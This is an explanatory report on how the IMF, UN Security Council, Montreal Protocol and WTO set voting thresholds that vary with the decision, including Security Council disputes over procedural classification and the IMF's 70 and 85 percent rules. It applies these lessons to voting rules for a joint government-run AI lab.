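# Voting thresholds that depend on the decision: the record of international organizations and its use for a joint AI lab

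## What it means for a voting threshold to depend on the decision

A voting threshold is the number or share of votes that a proposal needs in order to pass. Many international organizations have several. Their members might settle a meeting's agenda by simple majority, for instance, but need two-thirds or more to amend the founding treaty. The strictest thresholds usually apply to money, security and treaty amendments, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review. (Its author spent about 20 hours on it, claims no expertise and took much of the information from conversations with language models, so the pattern is a rough one.)

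Anyone drafting rules for a joint AI lab, a laboratory that several governments own and run together, faces the same kind of choice. They must decide whether halting a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, should take fewer votes than deploying the finished model. Most of the useful experience with voting thresholds that depend on the decision comes from four bodies.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that run short of foreign currency and monitors its members' exchange-rate policies. Members with larger economies generally hold more votes, and the majority required depends on the decision.

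The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). It can pass resolutions on peace and security that bind every UN member. Each Council member has one vote, but a permanent member can block most decisions alone.

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty under the 1985 Vienna Convention, limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties can change those limits through an "adjustment", a decision that binds them all without ratification.

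The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers trade agreements and handles disputes between its members. Its members normally decide by consensus, though the founding agreement also provides for votes.

### Three devices

A drafter can make one choice easier than another in three ways, and it is easy to run them together.

A *type-dependent threshold* is a required majority that varies with the kind of decision. Under the IMF's *Articles of Agreement* (2020), for example, suspending a member's voting rights takes 70 percent of the votes and expelling the member takes 85 percent. Restoring voting rights also takes 70 percent, so the threshold is the same for removing them and giving them back.

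A *direction-dependent threshold* requires more votes to move a single measure one way than the other. The IMF applies one to special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that it creates and distributes to its members. Raising the rate of distribution partway through an allocation period takes 85 percent of all votes, while lowering it takes only a majority of the votes cast.

A *reversed default* lets a proposal take effect unless enough members vote against it. The WTO adopts a panel's report on a trade dispute within 60 days unless a party appeals or the members reject it by consensus.

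By these definitions, a rule that sets a lower threshold for halting a run than for deploying a model is type-dependent. Such a rule doesn't specify how many votes it takes to restart the run. A drafter who cares about that needs a direction-dependent threshold for halting and resuming, or perhaps a reversed default under which the run stops on a set date unless members vote to continue.

One treaty can use more than one device. The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol, in *Article 2* from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required parties to halve their consumption of the main ozone-depleting gases from 1986 levels, starting in mid-1998. This was a reversed default, because the cut would apply unless two-thirds of the parties voting, with at least two-thirds of the parties' total consumption between them, decided otherwise. The same article let two-thirds of those voting tighten the limits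 with only half of total consumption between them. The pair of rules was therefore also direction-dependent, since cancelling the cut required support from parties with a larger share of consumption than tightening the limits did.

### The default outcome and the blocking share

The default outcome is what happens if members adopt no decision. If IMF members cannot agree on new quotas (the sums that members subscribe to the Fund), the old quotas and the votes that come with them stay in force. Under the 1987 Protocol, the halving of consumption would go ahead unless the parties agreed to cancel it. Countries that wanted the halving could therefore block its cancellation without a majority, if they made up more than a third of the parties voting or accounted for more than a third of total consumption.

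The smallest share of votes that can stop a proposal is the blocking share. If a proposal needs at least a share *t* of the votes, opponents can stop it with any share larger than 1 − *t*:

- At 85 percent, anything above 15 percent blocks.
- At 70 percent, anything above 30 percent blocks.
- At 50 percent, exactly half blocks, because a simple majority means *more* than half.

Suppose one member holds 16 percent of the votes. If a decision requires 85 percent, that member can block it alone, so it has a veto even though the treaty doesn't mention one. If the threshold is 70 percent, it needs allies with more than 14 percent to block the decision, and under simple majority it needs allies with 34 percent. Raising the threshold from 70 to 85 percent increases the votes needed to pass a decision by about a fifth, but halves the votes needed to block it.

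The usual account of this trade-off comes from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, whom Forethought quotes. They say a higher threshold raises "decision costs", because more states must agree, and lowers "exploitation costs", because fewer states can be outvoted. This account works well when the default is harmless, but less well when the default can hurt someone. The threshold therefore has to be judged together with the default, because if a dangerous activity continues until members vote to stop it, a high threshold for stopping it lets a small minority impose the danger on everyone else.

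### What the percentage is a percentage of

A threshold of 70 percent can mean 70 percent of all the votes that members hold (*total voting power*) or 70 percent of the yes and no votes cast (members *present and voting*). An abstention has the same effect as a no vote under the first rule but is left out of the count under the second.

Suppose a body has ten members with one vote each and a 70 percent threshold, and six vote yes, one votes no and three abstain. If the threshold applies to members present and voting, the proposal has six of seven votes, or about 86 percent, and passes. If it applies to total voting power, the proposal has six of ten and fails. The three abstainers can therefore defeat the proposal by not voting when the threshold applies to total voting power, but at least two of them would have to vote no when it applies only to members present and voting.

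The IMF uses both kinds of count. Its ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes cast, while its 70 and 85 percent majorities are shares of total voting power. Moving a decision from the ordinary rule to the 70 percent list therefore raises the required percentage and measures it against a larger total. The quorum for a meeting of the Board of Governors, the IMF's highest body, is a majority of the governors, holding at least two-thirds of total voting power. If the governors present hold only two-thirds and all of them vote, those with just over one-third of total voting power can pass an ordinary decision, but even a unanimous vote could not pass a measure that needs 70 percent.

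The Security Council instead requires a fixed number of yes votes, nine, under Article 27 of the UN Charter, which the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* reproduces. An abstention therefore does not help a proposal pass. On matters that are not procedural, the nine must include the "concurring votes of the permanent members", but in practice a permanent member can veto a proposal only by voting no. The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* recounts that resolution 2504 passed in 2020 with yes votes from France and all ten elected members, although the other four permanent members abstained. On procedural matters, even a permanent member's no vote does not by itself defeat a proposal, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024) explains.

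### Weighted votes and double majorities

Under weighted voting, some members hold more votes than others. The IMF divides 5.502 percent of its total votes, called "basic votes", equally among its members. *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*, an online summary of the treaty, puts the membership at 190, so each country's basic votes are about 0.03 percent of the total. Each country also gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, the money it subscribes to the IMF, so quotas determine nearly 95 percent of the votes.

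The IMF also changes the voting weights for a few decisions. In votes on whether to waive the conditions for using its resources or to bar a member from using them, a country that has drawn on the Fund loses one vote for every SDR 400,000 of its net drawings. A country whose currency the Fund has supplied to others gains votes at the same rate. A drafter can therefore make the balance of power vary with the decision by adjusting how many votes each member has, without changing the threshold.

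A double majority requires two majorities at once. For example, an amendment to the IMF's Articles needs the approval of three-fifths of the members, who must also hold 85 percent of the voting power. This rule gives small countries some say through their numbers and large ones through their voting power.

Voting under the Montreal Protocol originally depended on both the number of parties in favor and their share of consumption. The London Amendment, in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries that qualify for a delayed timetable and among all other parties. UNEP's current *Article 2* still requires both, in addition to an overall two-thirds majority.

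Requiring a majority in each group can make the blocking share much smaller. If thirty parties vote on an adjustment, twenty from the developing-country group and ten from the other, the adjustment needs twenty yes votes overall, including at least eleven from the larger group and six from the smaller. Five no votes from the smaller group are enough to stop it, whereas opponents would need eleven under the two-thirds rule alone.

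### Consensus

Consensus means adopting a decision without a vote because no member present formally objects. South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) sets out this definition, which comes from a footnote to Article IX of the WTO's founding agreement. The same article keeps voting as a fallback for when consensus fails. Consensus is weaker than strict unanimity, which requires a yes from every member. A government that dislikes a proposal lets it through if it stays silent or sends nobody to the meeting.

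Under a consensus rule, the single no in the ten-member vote above would have blocked the proposal, and the three abstentions would have had no effect.

The WTO uses a version of the reversed default, called *reverse consensus*, for panel reports. The members' Dispute Settlement Body decides by consensus under Article 2 of the WTO's rules on disputes. But if no party appeals, a panel report is adopted unless there is a consensus *not* to adopt it, so a single member can secure adoption by objecting to the report's rejection.

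### The main thresholds side by side

The IMF percentages below come from a list by the Fund's Legal Department in IMF (2016), checked against the Articles. The WTO's special majorities come from Forethought. A threshold is "type-dependent" only in relation to the other thresholds in the same body.

| Body | Decision | What it takes | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | Ordinary decisions | Majority of votes cast | Type-dependent |
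| IMF | Setting charges and the SDR interest rate; suspending or restoring voting rights | 70 percent of total voting power | Type-dependent |
| IMF | Changing quotas; selling gold; allocating SDRs | 85 percent of total voting power | Type-dependent |
| IMF | Changing the rate of SDR allocation during a period | 85 percent of total voting power to raise it; majority of votes cast to lower it | Direction-dependent |
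| Security Council | Procedural matters | Nine yes votes of fifteen | Type-dependent |
| Security Council | All other matters | Nine yes votes of fifteen, and no permanent member voting no | Type-dependent |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 text | Cancelling the 50 percent cut | Two-thirds of parties present and voting, with two-thirds of consumption; otherwise the cut applies | Reversed default; direction-dependent when compared with tightening |
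| Montreal Protocol, 1987 text | Tightening limits by adjustment | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds of parties present and voting, with half of consumption | Direction-dependent when compared with cancelling the cut |
| Montreal Protocol, current text | Adjusting limits | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds of parties present and voting, with a majority in each of two groups | Type-dependent (amendments follow a separate procedure) |
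| WTO | Most decisions | Consensus, with voting as a fallback | Type-dependent |
| WTO | Admitting a member | Two-thirds of members, if it comes to a vote | Type-dependent |
| WTO | Waiving an obligation; interpreting the agreements | Three-quarters of members, if it comes to a vote | Type-dependent |
| WTO | Adopting a panel report | Automatic, unless a party appeals or members reject it by consensus | Reversed default |

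## Deciding who classifies a decision: procedural and substantive votes in the UN Security Council

A body whose voting thresholds depend on the type of decision needs a way to decide which type each proposal is. Members of the UN Security Council have argued over this since 1946. Article 27 of the UN Charter has one paragraph for "procedural matters" and another for "all other matters", which diplomats call substantive, but it defines neither. Since a permanent member can veto only substantive proposals, it has a reason to call any proposal it dislikes substantive.

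### Who can block each kind of vote

The Council began with eleven members and needed seven yes votes. Charter amendments that took effect on 31 August 1965 enlarged it to fifteen and raised the requirement to nine, according to the United Nations' *Article 27*, a record of the Council's voting practice from 1959 to 1966.

Any seven members can now defeat a procedural or substantive proposal by voting no, abstaining or staying away, because the other eight are one vote short of the nine required. In the original Council, five members could do this.

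The enlargement also meant that the permanent members could no longer block a resolution by abstaining together. In the old Council, five abstentions would have left six possible yes votes, one too few. In the present Council, the ten elected members can pass a resolution even if all five abstain. If the five agree, they still need four elected members to join them.

The Charter's phrase "concurring votes" seems to require a yes vote from each of the five permanent members, but the Council has accepted abstentions by permanent members from the start. *Article 27*, in the United Nations volume for 1946 to 1954, counts 64 apparently substantive decisions on which at least one permanent member abstained. In March 1949, the Council recommended Israel for UN membership by nine votes to one, with a permanent member abstaining. Some elected members doubted that this satisfied the Charter, but nobody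 formally challenged the president's ruling that it did. When the Council passed resolutions on the Korean War during a Soviet boycott in 1950, the Soviet Union called them illegal, and other members replied that an absence counted as an abstention.

Portugal objected in 1966, after two permanent members had abstained on a resolution about Southern Rhodesia. It argued that the practice of not counting abstentions as vetoes began when the permanent members could block a decision by abstaining together, and shouldn't continue now that they couldn't. The UN's lawyers studied the argument and did not support it. A drafter who wants only a no vote to count as a veto can avoid this dispute by writing "with no permanent member voting against".

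### The San Francisco statement

At the 1945 San Francisco conference, which finalized the Charter, a committee sent questions about voting to the four sponsoring governments: China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Diplomats call their joint reply, which France also endorsed, the San Francisco statement.

In the first part, the governments listed decisions they considered procedural: adopting the Council's own rules, setting the time and place of its meetings, establishing bodies it needed for its work, and inviting other states to take part. No single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute. "Beyond this point", however, a decision might start "a chain of events" that ended in enforcement measures, so the permanent members had to agree even to an investigation. These categories overlap. Setting up a subcommittee to hear witnesses, for example,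 both establishes a body the Council needs for its work and starts an investigation.

The second part dealt with doubtful cases. The governments thought it unlikely that any important matter would be in doubt. If one were, deciding whether it was procedural would itself need the votes of all the permanent members. The Council calls this decision the "preliminary question".

A permanent member could therefore block a proposal by voting no twice. Its first no would defeat the motion to treat the proposal as procedural, which made the proposal substantive, and its second would defeat the proposal itself. This "double veto" let a permanent member extend its veto to almost any proposal whose classification could be disputed. Sievers and Daws write in *Is the process for recommending an SG a "procedural" or a "substantive" question?*, an online supplement to their book on Council procedure, that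 the Council has never required a permanent member to give convincing grounds for its classification.

Members disagreed about whether the statement bound anyone. One permanent member held that it bound all five, because the Charter might not have come into force without it. Others called it a statement of general attitude. Several elected members pointed out that the statement was not part of the Charter and that no organ of the conference had endorsed it.

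### Six votes on the preliminary question

The United Nations' two volumes describe six occasions when the Council voted on whether a proposal was procedural. Tallies here and below give yes votes, no votes and abstentions, in that order.

| Date | Proposal | President | Is it procedural? | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1946 | Keep the Spanish question on the Council's list | Mexico | 8–2–1 | Substantive |
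| August 1946 | Postpone voting on two membership applications | Poland | 5–4–2 | Substantive |
| September 1947 | Ask the General Assembly for recommendations on Greek border incidents | Soviet Union | 8–2–1 | Substantive |
| May 1948 | Set up a subcommittee on Czechoslovakia | France | 8–2–1 | Substantive |
| September 1950 | Invite the government in Beijing | United Kingdom | 9–1–1 | Procedural |
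| September 1959 | Set up a subcommittee on Laos | Italy | 10–1–0 | Procedural |

A majority of at least eight favored the procedural label in five of these votes, and it prevailed in two. (The motion of August 1946 failed for lack of seven votes.)

*Czechoslovakia, 1948.* After the Communist takeover in Prague, the Council considered a Chilean proposal for a subcommittee to hear evidence. Supporters said the Charter's article on subsidiary bodies appears under the heading "Procedure". Opponents said the subcommittee's work would be an investigation. Both sides cited the San Francisco statement.

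The Council's French president first asked members to vote on whether the proposal was procedural. Eight members said yes, the Soviet Union and Ukraine (then a Soviet republic with its own UN seat) said no, and France abstained, as the UN lawyer Yuen-li Liang recorded in *Notes on Legal Questions Concerning the United Nations* (1949). The president ruled that the Soviet no vote made the proposal substantive, and four elected members challenged him. Under Rule 30 of the Council's rules, a president's ruling stands unless members overrule it. He asked who objected, and six members did, one short of the seven required. The United Kingdom and the United States had just voted to call the proposal procedural, but both abstained on overruling him, perhaps because they had their own vetoes to protect. The Soviet Union then vetoed the proposal, which had nine votes in favor.

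*The invitation to Beijing, 1950.* While the Council was discussing a complaint of armed invasion of Taiwan (Formosa), Ecuador proposed inviting a representative of the People's Republic of China. The Republic of China, whose government had moved to Taiwan, still held China's permanent seat. The invitation received exactly seven votes, and two permanent members voted against it.

When the Council then voted 9–1–1 that the invitation was procedural, the Republic of China's delegate said that his no vote had vetoed the motion. The British president ruled that it had not. The delegate said the president had no power to make this ruling and offered to submit it to the International Court of Justice. The president treated his remarks as a challenge under Rule 30 and asked for a vote on it. No member voted for or against the challenge, or abstained. The president concluded that his ruling and the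 invitation stood.

In 1959, France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a subcommittee to examine statements about Laos, receive documents and make inquiries. The Soviet Union had blocked a very similar one in 1948. This time it asked for a vote on the preliminary question of whether the proposal was procedural, and was the only member to vote no. Under the San Francisco statement, that vote should have been enough to make the proposal substantive, but the Council's Italian president ruled that it was procedural. Three permanent members supported him, arguing that the statement covered different circumstances. Nobody asked for a vote on the ruling, and the Council created the subcommittee by ten votes to one, over Soviet protests that this was illegal.

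In these cases, the president's ruling and the way he put the question mattered more than the merits of either label. In June 1946 the Council's president, from Mexico, asked who *supported* his ruling that the Spanish proposal was procedural. Eight members did, but two permanent members voted no, and he concluded that they had overruled him. The presidents in the 1948 and 1950 cases asked who *opposed* their rulings, so overturning them took seven votes. Today it would take nine, so a ruling put to the Council in this way would survive if seven members, including the president's own country, did not vote against it.

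This is a lot of power for an office that rotates every month, and the president may have an interest in the result. In September 1947 the Soviet delegate was presiding when his country voted against calling the Greek proposal procedural. He ruled that that vote had defeated the motion, and nobody challenged him.

### Why the open disputes faded

The Council has not voted on the preliminary question since 1959, although the Council never settled who should answer that question. In *Eight points on 'preliminary question' or 'double veto'* (2020), Sievers and Daws say it is firmly established that a permanent member can veto the classification. Elsewhere they say that the Laos case leaves "a window of uncertainty". The uncertainty seems larger, since the British president also disregarded a permanent member's no vote in 1950.

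Disputes over classification became rare partly because members came to agree on most of the decisions that count as procedural. UN records of the Council's practice up to 1958 list ten kinds, including adopting and ordering the agenda, inviting speakers, adjourning a meeting and calling an emergency session of the General Assembly. In 1949 the Assembly had recommended a longer list of 35 categories, which included setting up subsidiary bodies, but the Council did not debate the Assembly's list.

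The agreed list never included subsidiary bodies, the subject of the Czechoslovak and Laotian disputes. Sievers and Daws explain in *Is unanimity required for Security Council missions to the field?* that the Council avoided the problem when it began to create these bodies in resolutions that also dealt with the substance of a conflict. A permanent member could veto such a resolution anyway, so nobody needed to classify the part about the new body.

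The drawback of that solution is clearest in the Council's visits to conflict areas. The Council used to authorize visits by resolution, most recently in 1995. It now does so through a letter from its president, which requires consensus, more agreement than the Charter requires for imposing sanctions. Even an elected member can therefore hold up a visit. British diplomats complained in 2016 that delay over a visit to Burundi had weakened the Council's message, and objections from some members stopped a visit to Yemen. Going back to resolutions would help if the only opponents were elected members, but a permanent member could revive the double veto.

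### Procedural votes since 2000

Members still vote on matters that everyone accepts as procedural. Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* (2024) counts 160 such votes between 1946 and 1991 and none from 1993 through 1999. In *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, Sievers and Daws list 32 from 2000 to August 2025, with five in the 2000s, twelve in the 2010s and fifteen since 2020. (Their text gives thirteen for the 2010s, but their list has twelve.) Nineteen concerned the agenda, and most of the others concerned invitations to speakers or motions to adjourn. The Council adopts its agenda at the start of every formal meeting, so a member that doesn't want the meeting to happen objects then.

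The Council held at least five more such votes in 2026, all on whether to meet about Iran, and each passed 11–2–2 with Russia and China voting against. The tallies come from TASS's *Russia, China oppose holding UNSC meeting to discuss Sanctions Committee report* for March, Iran International's *نتنياهو* (2026) for June, Al-Ahed News' *Russia, China Reject UN Security Council Meeting on Iran* (2026) for July, ABNA's *Russia and China Reject Efforts to Revive UN Sanctions Mechanism Against Iran* for September and Kayhan's *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس* (2026) for October. Several of these outlets are state-run or partisan, though they include both supporters and opponents of the Iranian government. These votes bring the total since 2000 to at least 37, or 38 with a February 2022 vote to call an emergency session of the General Assembly, which Sievers and Daws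 leave out of their list.

Three of the votes on the agenda give an idea of how the rule works:

- In 2014 ten members asked for a meeting on human rights in North Korea. China objected, and the Council adopted the agenda 11–2–2. Similar meetings in 2015 and 2016 went ahead with exactly nine votes. In both years nine members had requested the meeting, so the sponsors knew beforehand that they would win.
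- On 31 January 2022 the United States wanted a public meeting on the Russian troops at Ukraine's border. Russia called this "megaphone diplomacy" and asked for a vote, which it lost 10–2–3. The meeting went ahead, and Russia invaded less than four weeks later.
- On 25 March 2024 Russia wanted a meeting on the 25th anniversary of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The vote was 3–0–12. Nobody voted against the meeting, and under a rule that counted only members present and voting the agenda would have passed unanimously. But the Council needs nine yes votes, so there was no meeting.

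Russia tried again three days later and got six votes. In between, it demanded votes on the agendas of four other meetings, apparently in protest, and the Council adopted all four unanimously. The record of eight procedural votes in 2024 therefore somewhat exaggerates how contested procedure had become.

Of the 32 votes on the list, 18 passed, five of them unanimously, and 14 failed. In the other 13 that passed, the Council overrode objections from China, Russia or both. It never overrode objections from France, the United Kingdom or the United States. At least eleven of the 14 failed proposals were Russian. Article 27(2) treats all fifteen members alike, but in this period it mainly helped the Western permanent members, who could usually win nine votes or keep Russia from winning them.

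### What members can do without the veto

The Council produced the same tally twice within a week in September 2026, with opposite results. On 10 September it voted 11–2–2 to hold a meeting on Iran and the committee that oversees sanctions against it. On 17 September it voted 11–2–2 on an American draft to keep a panel of experts monitoring those sanctions for another year. The second vote was substantive, so the Russian and Chinese no votes killed the draft, as reported in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). (Both countries deny that the sanctions are still in force.)

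Members had also failed to agree on who should chair the sanctions committee, so it could not work. In March, Russia and China had objected to the Council's monthly program because it included a briefing on that committee, and the program was not adopted, according to Business Standard's *Russia, China block US UNSC Presidency's Programme of Work over Iran crisis* (2026). Ten days later, eleven members were able to force the meeting by a procedural vote, but they had no similar way to get the committee running.

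A procedural vote can also move a matter to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly created this route in November 1950 with resolution 377 A (V), "Uniting for Peace". If disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly can take up the matter and recommend collective measures, including armed force. The Council can call an emergency session for this purpose by a procedural vote, which required seven votes in 1950 and now requires nine. A majority of UN members can also request one.

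The Council used this power over the Congo in September 1960. The Soviet Union argued that calling a session required the permanent members to agree, but the Council treated the matter as procedural and adopted the American draft by 8 votes to 2, with 1 abstention.

In February 2022 two Council votes again had the same tally but different outcomes. On 25 February, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored its invasion of Ukraine; the vote was 11 to 1, with 3 abstentions. Two days later the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly by the same vote, and Russia could not block it because the decision was procedural. On 2 March the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, with 141 countries in favor and 5 against. But the Assembly can only recommend such action, and Russia did not withdraw.

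Since April 2022 the Assembly has met after every veto, even without a request from the Council. Its resolution 76/262 requires a debate within ten working days and invites the country that cast the veto to speak first. The Assembly held one on 1 October 2026 about the Iranian panel, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Such a debate cannot reverse the veto. Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara on 30 October 2026, one day before the mandate of the UN mission there was due to end. The Assembly's debate was set for 10 November, so the mandate expired by default before the debate could begin. The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto* cites local reports that a small UN team began closing the mission on 1 November.

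### Options for naming a classifier

A joint AI lab would have the same problem whenever a proposal fit two categories. Suppose the lab has ten members with one vote each, and needs six votes to allow outside tests of a model and seven to deploy it. If someone proposes giving the model to twenty companies for "testing", whoever decides whether this counts as deployment also decides whether six votes are enough.

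The simplest option is to list the decisions in the founding agreement, as the IMF does with its special majorities. The list needs a rule for anything missing from it, such as applying the higher threshold, and another for mixed proposals. The Spanish dispute of 1946 arose because the draft's operative part only kept an item on the Council's list, while its preamble contained conclusions about the substance. If inspections of the lab are supposed to be easy to order, the list should name them. Otherwise, opponents could use the "chain of events" argument to claim that an inspection is the first step toward halting the run.

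Letting the members vote on how to classify doubtful cases is of limited use, because the threshold for classifying a proposal becomes the threshold for approving it, at least if members classify according to the result they want. If six of the ten can classify a proposal as testing, the same six can then approve it. If it takes seven to classify it as testing, those seven could have approved it as deployment. Members don't always vote this way. In 1950, one of the two permanent members that opposed the invitation to Beijing did not vote against calling it procedural. Giving one member a veto over classification is even worse if that member can also veto deployment, because it can then block any proposal that resembles deployment.

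A chair can rule quickly, which matters if a training run is in progress. If the chair has this power, the agreement should say how many votes overturn a ruling and require objectors to find those votes, as Rule 30 does. It should also replace the chair when the chair's own government has a special stake in the result. The Charter similarly requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions on its peaceful settlement, but someone still has to decide what counts as a dispute. When Syria and Lebanon brought a complaint against France and the United Kingdom in 1946, both permanent members denied that it was a dispute. The Council avoided the question only because they offered to abstain anyway.

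The last option is to have an outsider classify the decision, such as a standing legal officer or a court. The Republic of China's delegate proposed asking the International Court of Justice in 1950, but the Council did not take up the proposal, so its record doesn't show how well this would work. An outsider has less interest in the result than the members do, but may take longer to answer. The agreement would therefore need a deadline for the ruling and a rule on whether the run continues or the model stays undeployed in the meantime.

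Whoever classifies a decision should do so before the members vote on it. The Soviet president of the Council argued for this in 1947, saying that the Council should not vote before it knew which majority applied, but the Council overruled him by eight votes to two. His opponents said that classifying first was often unnecessary, since the label matters only if a permanent member votes no and the proposal otherwise has enough support. Classifying only when the label matters would save a lab some time too, but after the vote everyone would know which label would make the proposal pass.

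## Setting a majority and finding who can block it: the IMF's 70 and 85 percent rules

If the founders of a joint lab list the decisions that need a special majority, as the IMF does, they avoid many of the disputes over classification that the Security Council had. But they still have to choose a threshold for each decision. A threshold of 85 percent can give a veto to one member, several or none, depending on each member's share of the votes.

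### Who holds the votes

Every IMF member gets the same number of basic votes, which matter much more to small countries than to large ones. Ethiopia has 3,007 votes from its quota of SDR 300.7 million. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*, puts its total at 4,459, so about 1,452, or a third, must be basic votes. For Japan, basic votes are less than half a percent of the total.

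Each IMF member used to have a fixed 250 basic votes, according to Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*. As members raised their quotas, basic votes fell from over 14 percent of all votes in 1956 to 2.1 percent in 1999, even though many small countries had joined. The Articles now prevent this by setting basic votes as a percentage of the total. A lab that wants to guarantee small members some influence should do the same, because a fixed number of votes becomes a smaller share of the total as the larger members put in more money.

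The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes. The other shares in this table follow from quota shares in the IMF staff paper *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (November 2025).

| Member or group | Share of votes | Can it block at 85 percent? | Can it block at 70 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5 percent | Yes | No |
| 25 EU states (all but Finland and Italy) | 22.0 percent | Yes, if they vote together | No |
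| Japan | 6.1 percent | No | No |
| China | 6.1 percent | No | No |
| Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa | 14.1 percent | No | No |

Italy had 3.3 percent of the votes in 1999, so the full EU probably has about a quarter today. That's well above the American share, but the EU states have to agree among themselves before they can use it. The five countries in the last row fall just short of the share needed to block an 85 percent decision. With Indonesia, they would have enough, at 15.1 percent.

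One country can block an 85 percent decision, but blocking a 70 percent decision takes at least four, and more than four without the United States. The United States, Japan and Germany together have only about 28 percent of the votes, although they could block with France.

### Which decisions take 70 percent and which take 85

The IMF's special majorities follow a rough pattern. The Fund often requires 70 percent to set a figure or deal with a single case, and 85 percent to change the underlying arrangement. The list that the IMF's Legal Department drew up in 2016 has several pairs of this kind:

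| Subject | 70 percent | 85 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | Choosing how members pay for an increase | Changing the quotas |
| Repayment of loans | Postponing a member's repayment | Changing the required repayment periods |
| Value of the SDR | Changing the method of valuation | Changing the principle of valuation |
| Assets in a special account for gold profits | Moving them to the Fund's general account | Using them to help developing countries with their balance of payments |
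| A member that breaks its obligations | Suspending or restoring its voting rights | Expelling it, which also takes a majority of the governors |

The pattern doesn't explain everything. Expelling a member, for example, is a single case, but it is also the most serious thing the Fund can do to a country. The pair on the value of the SDR could also produce a dispute like the one in the Security Council, since a government that dislikes a new formula has a reason to call it a change of principle. The Articles make such a dispute more likely by requiring 85 percent for a "fundamental change" in how the Fund applies the existing principle.

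The rules on voting rights and on quotas set the same threshold for a change in either direction, which favors whatever is already in place. Members with more than 30 percent of the votes can block the suspension of a country's voting rights, or keep a suspension from being lifted. If a lab required 70 percent both to halt a training run and to resume it, a minority of that size could keep the run in whatever state it was in when the vote took place.

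The quota rule goes further because quotas determine votes. Any group with more than 15 percent of the votes can block a change that would reduce its share, and so keep the votes it needs to block the next one.

### From four-fifths to 85 percent

When British and American officials planned the Fund during the Second World War, the American draft required a special majority of four-fifths of the votes for a few major decisions. The British delegation, led by the economist John Maynard Keynes, preferred a simple majority for all decisions.

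Keynes thought the American plan could hurt the United States. In a speech to the House of Lords in May 1943, which Leech quotes, he imagined the gold-producing countries blocking an American attempt to change the gold value of the dollar while gold was flooding in. Two months later he wrote to the economist Jacob Viner that the 80 percent rule would limit American power to make changes "as much as it would increase its power to stop undesired changes".

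The United States got its way, and the 1944 Articles required four-fifths of the votes for quota changes. Leech puts the American share at 33 percent at that time, enough for a veto even at a 70 percent threshold. By choosing 80 percent, the Americans also gave a veto to any group of other countries with more than a fifth of the votes, which was the danger Keynes had described.

As the American share fell, the veto depended more on the exact threshold. In 1999 the United States had 17.55 percent of the votes, enough to block at 85 percent but not at 80. Leech says in a footnote that the Fund raised the threshold in 1969 so that the United States could contribute a smaller share of the money and keep its veto, but he cites no document for this, and other governments may also have wanted the change.

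The higher threshold could also serve the interests of the European Community states. In Leech's 1999 figures, five of the six founding members (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands) together had 18.5 percent of the votes, enough to block a decision at 85 percent but not at 80. They would have had the same joint veto in 1969 if their share was already above 15 percent. This does not show that European governments asked for the higher threshold.

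The change did not apply to every decision at once. The first amendment to the Articles, which took effect in July 1969, created the SDR. When the governors approved a second amendment in April 1976, members with 80 percent of the votes still had to accept it before it could take effect (Gold 1976, *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund*). Amendments now require 85 percent.

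The second amendment, in force since 1978, added decisions to the 85 percent list. In 1971 the United States had stopped exchanging other governments' dollars for gold, and the system of fixed exchange rates had broken down. The new Articles let each country choose its own exchange arrangements, but allowed the Fund, with 85 percent of the votes, to recommend a general system. Joseph Gold, who was the Fund's general counsel, noted that the United States was the only country that could block such a recommendation alone, but that any "organized or ad hoc group" with more than 15 percent of the votes could also block it.

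He also justified the high threshold on the grounds that the recommendation, which countries could ignore, was useful only if most of them meant to follow it. A vote of 85 percent would give some assurance that they did. This is a good argument for decisions that members carry out themselves, but a weaker one for decisions that the organization's own staff can carry out, such as switching off a computer.

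Gold describes another use of the 85 percent rule that has the opposite effect. If the Fund ever brought back fixed rates, a country could stop maintaining the official value of its currency unless the Fund objected by an 85 percent majority. Because the threshold applies to the objection, the country's action is hard to stop, and the United States alone could prevent the Fund from objecting.

### Leech's measurements of voting power

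Leech tested Keynes's warning mathematically, starting from the observation that a member's power to affect results can differ a lot from its share of the votes.

Suppose three governments own a lab and have 50, 49 and 1 of its 100 votes. Under a simple majority, the largest member can pass a proposal with the support of either of the other two, but those two can't pass anything without the largest member. The government with 49 votes therefore has no more influence than the government with one.

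A member has a "swing" when its vote decides the result, given how the others vote. The three governments can vote yes or no in eight combinations, and a proposal passes in three of them. The largest member has three swings and each of the others has one. A member's *Banzhaf index*, the measure Leech uses, is its share of all the swings, so the largest member has 60 percent and the others have 20 percent each.

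If the lab instead requires 85 percent, a proposal passes only if both large members support it, so they have two swings each and the smallest has none. The largest member's score falls from 60 to 50 percent, even though it can still block any proposal.

Leech uses two measures from the sociologist James Coleman to separate the power to block proposals from the power to get them passed. The *power to prevent action* is the share of winning combinations that would lose if a member withdrew its support. The *power to initiate action* is the share of losing combinations that would win if the member added its support. For the largest government in the example, raising the threshold to 85 percent leaves the power to prevent action at 100 percent but cuts the power to initiate action from three-fifths to one-third.

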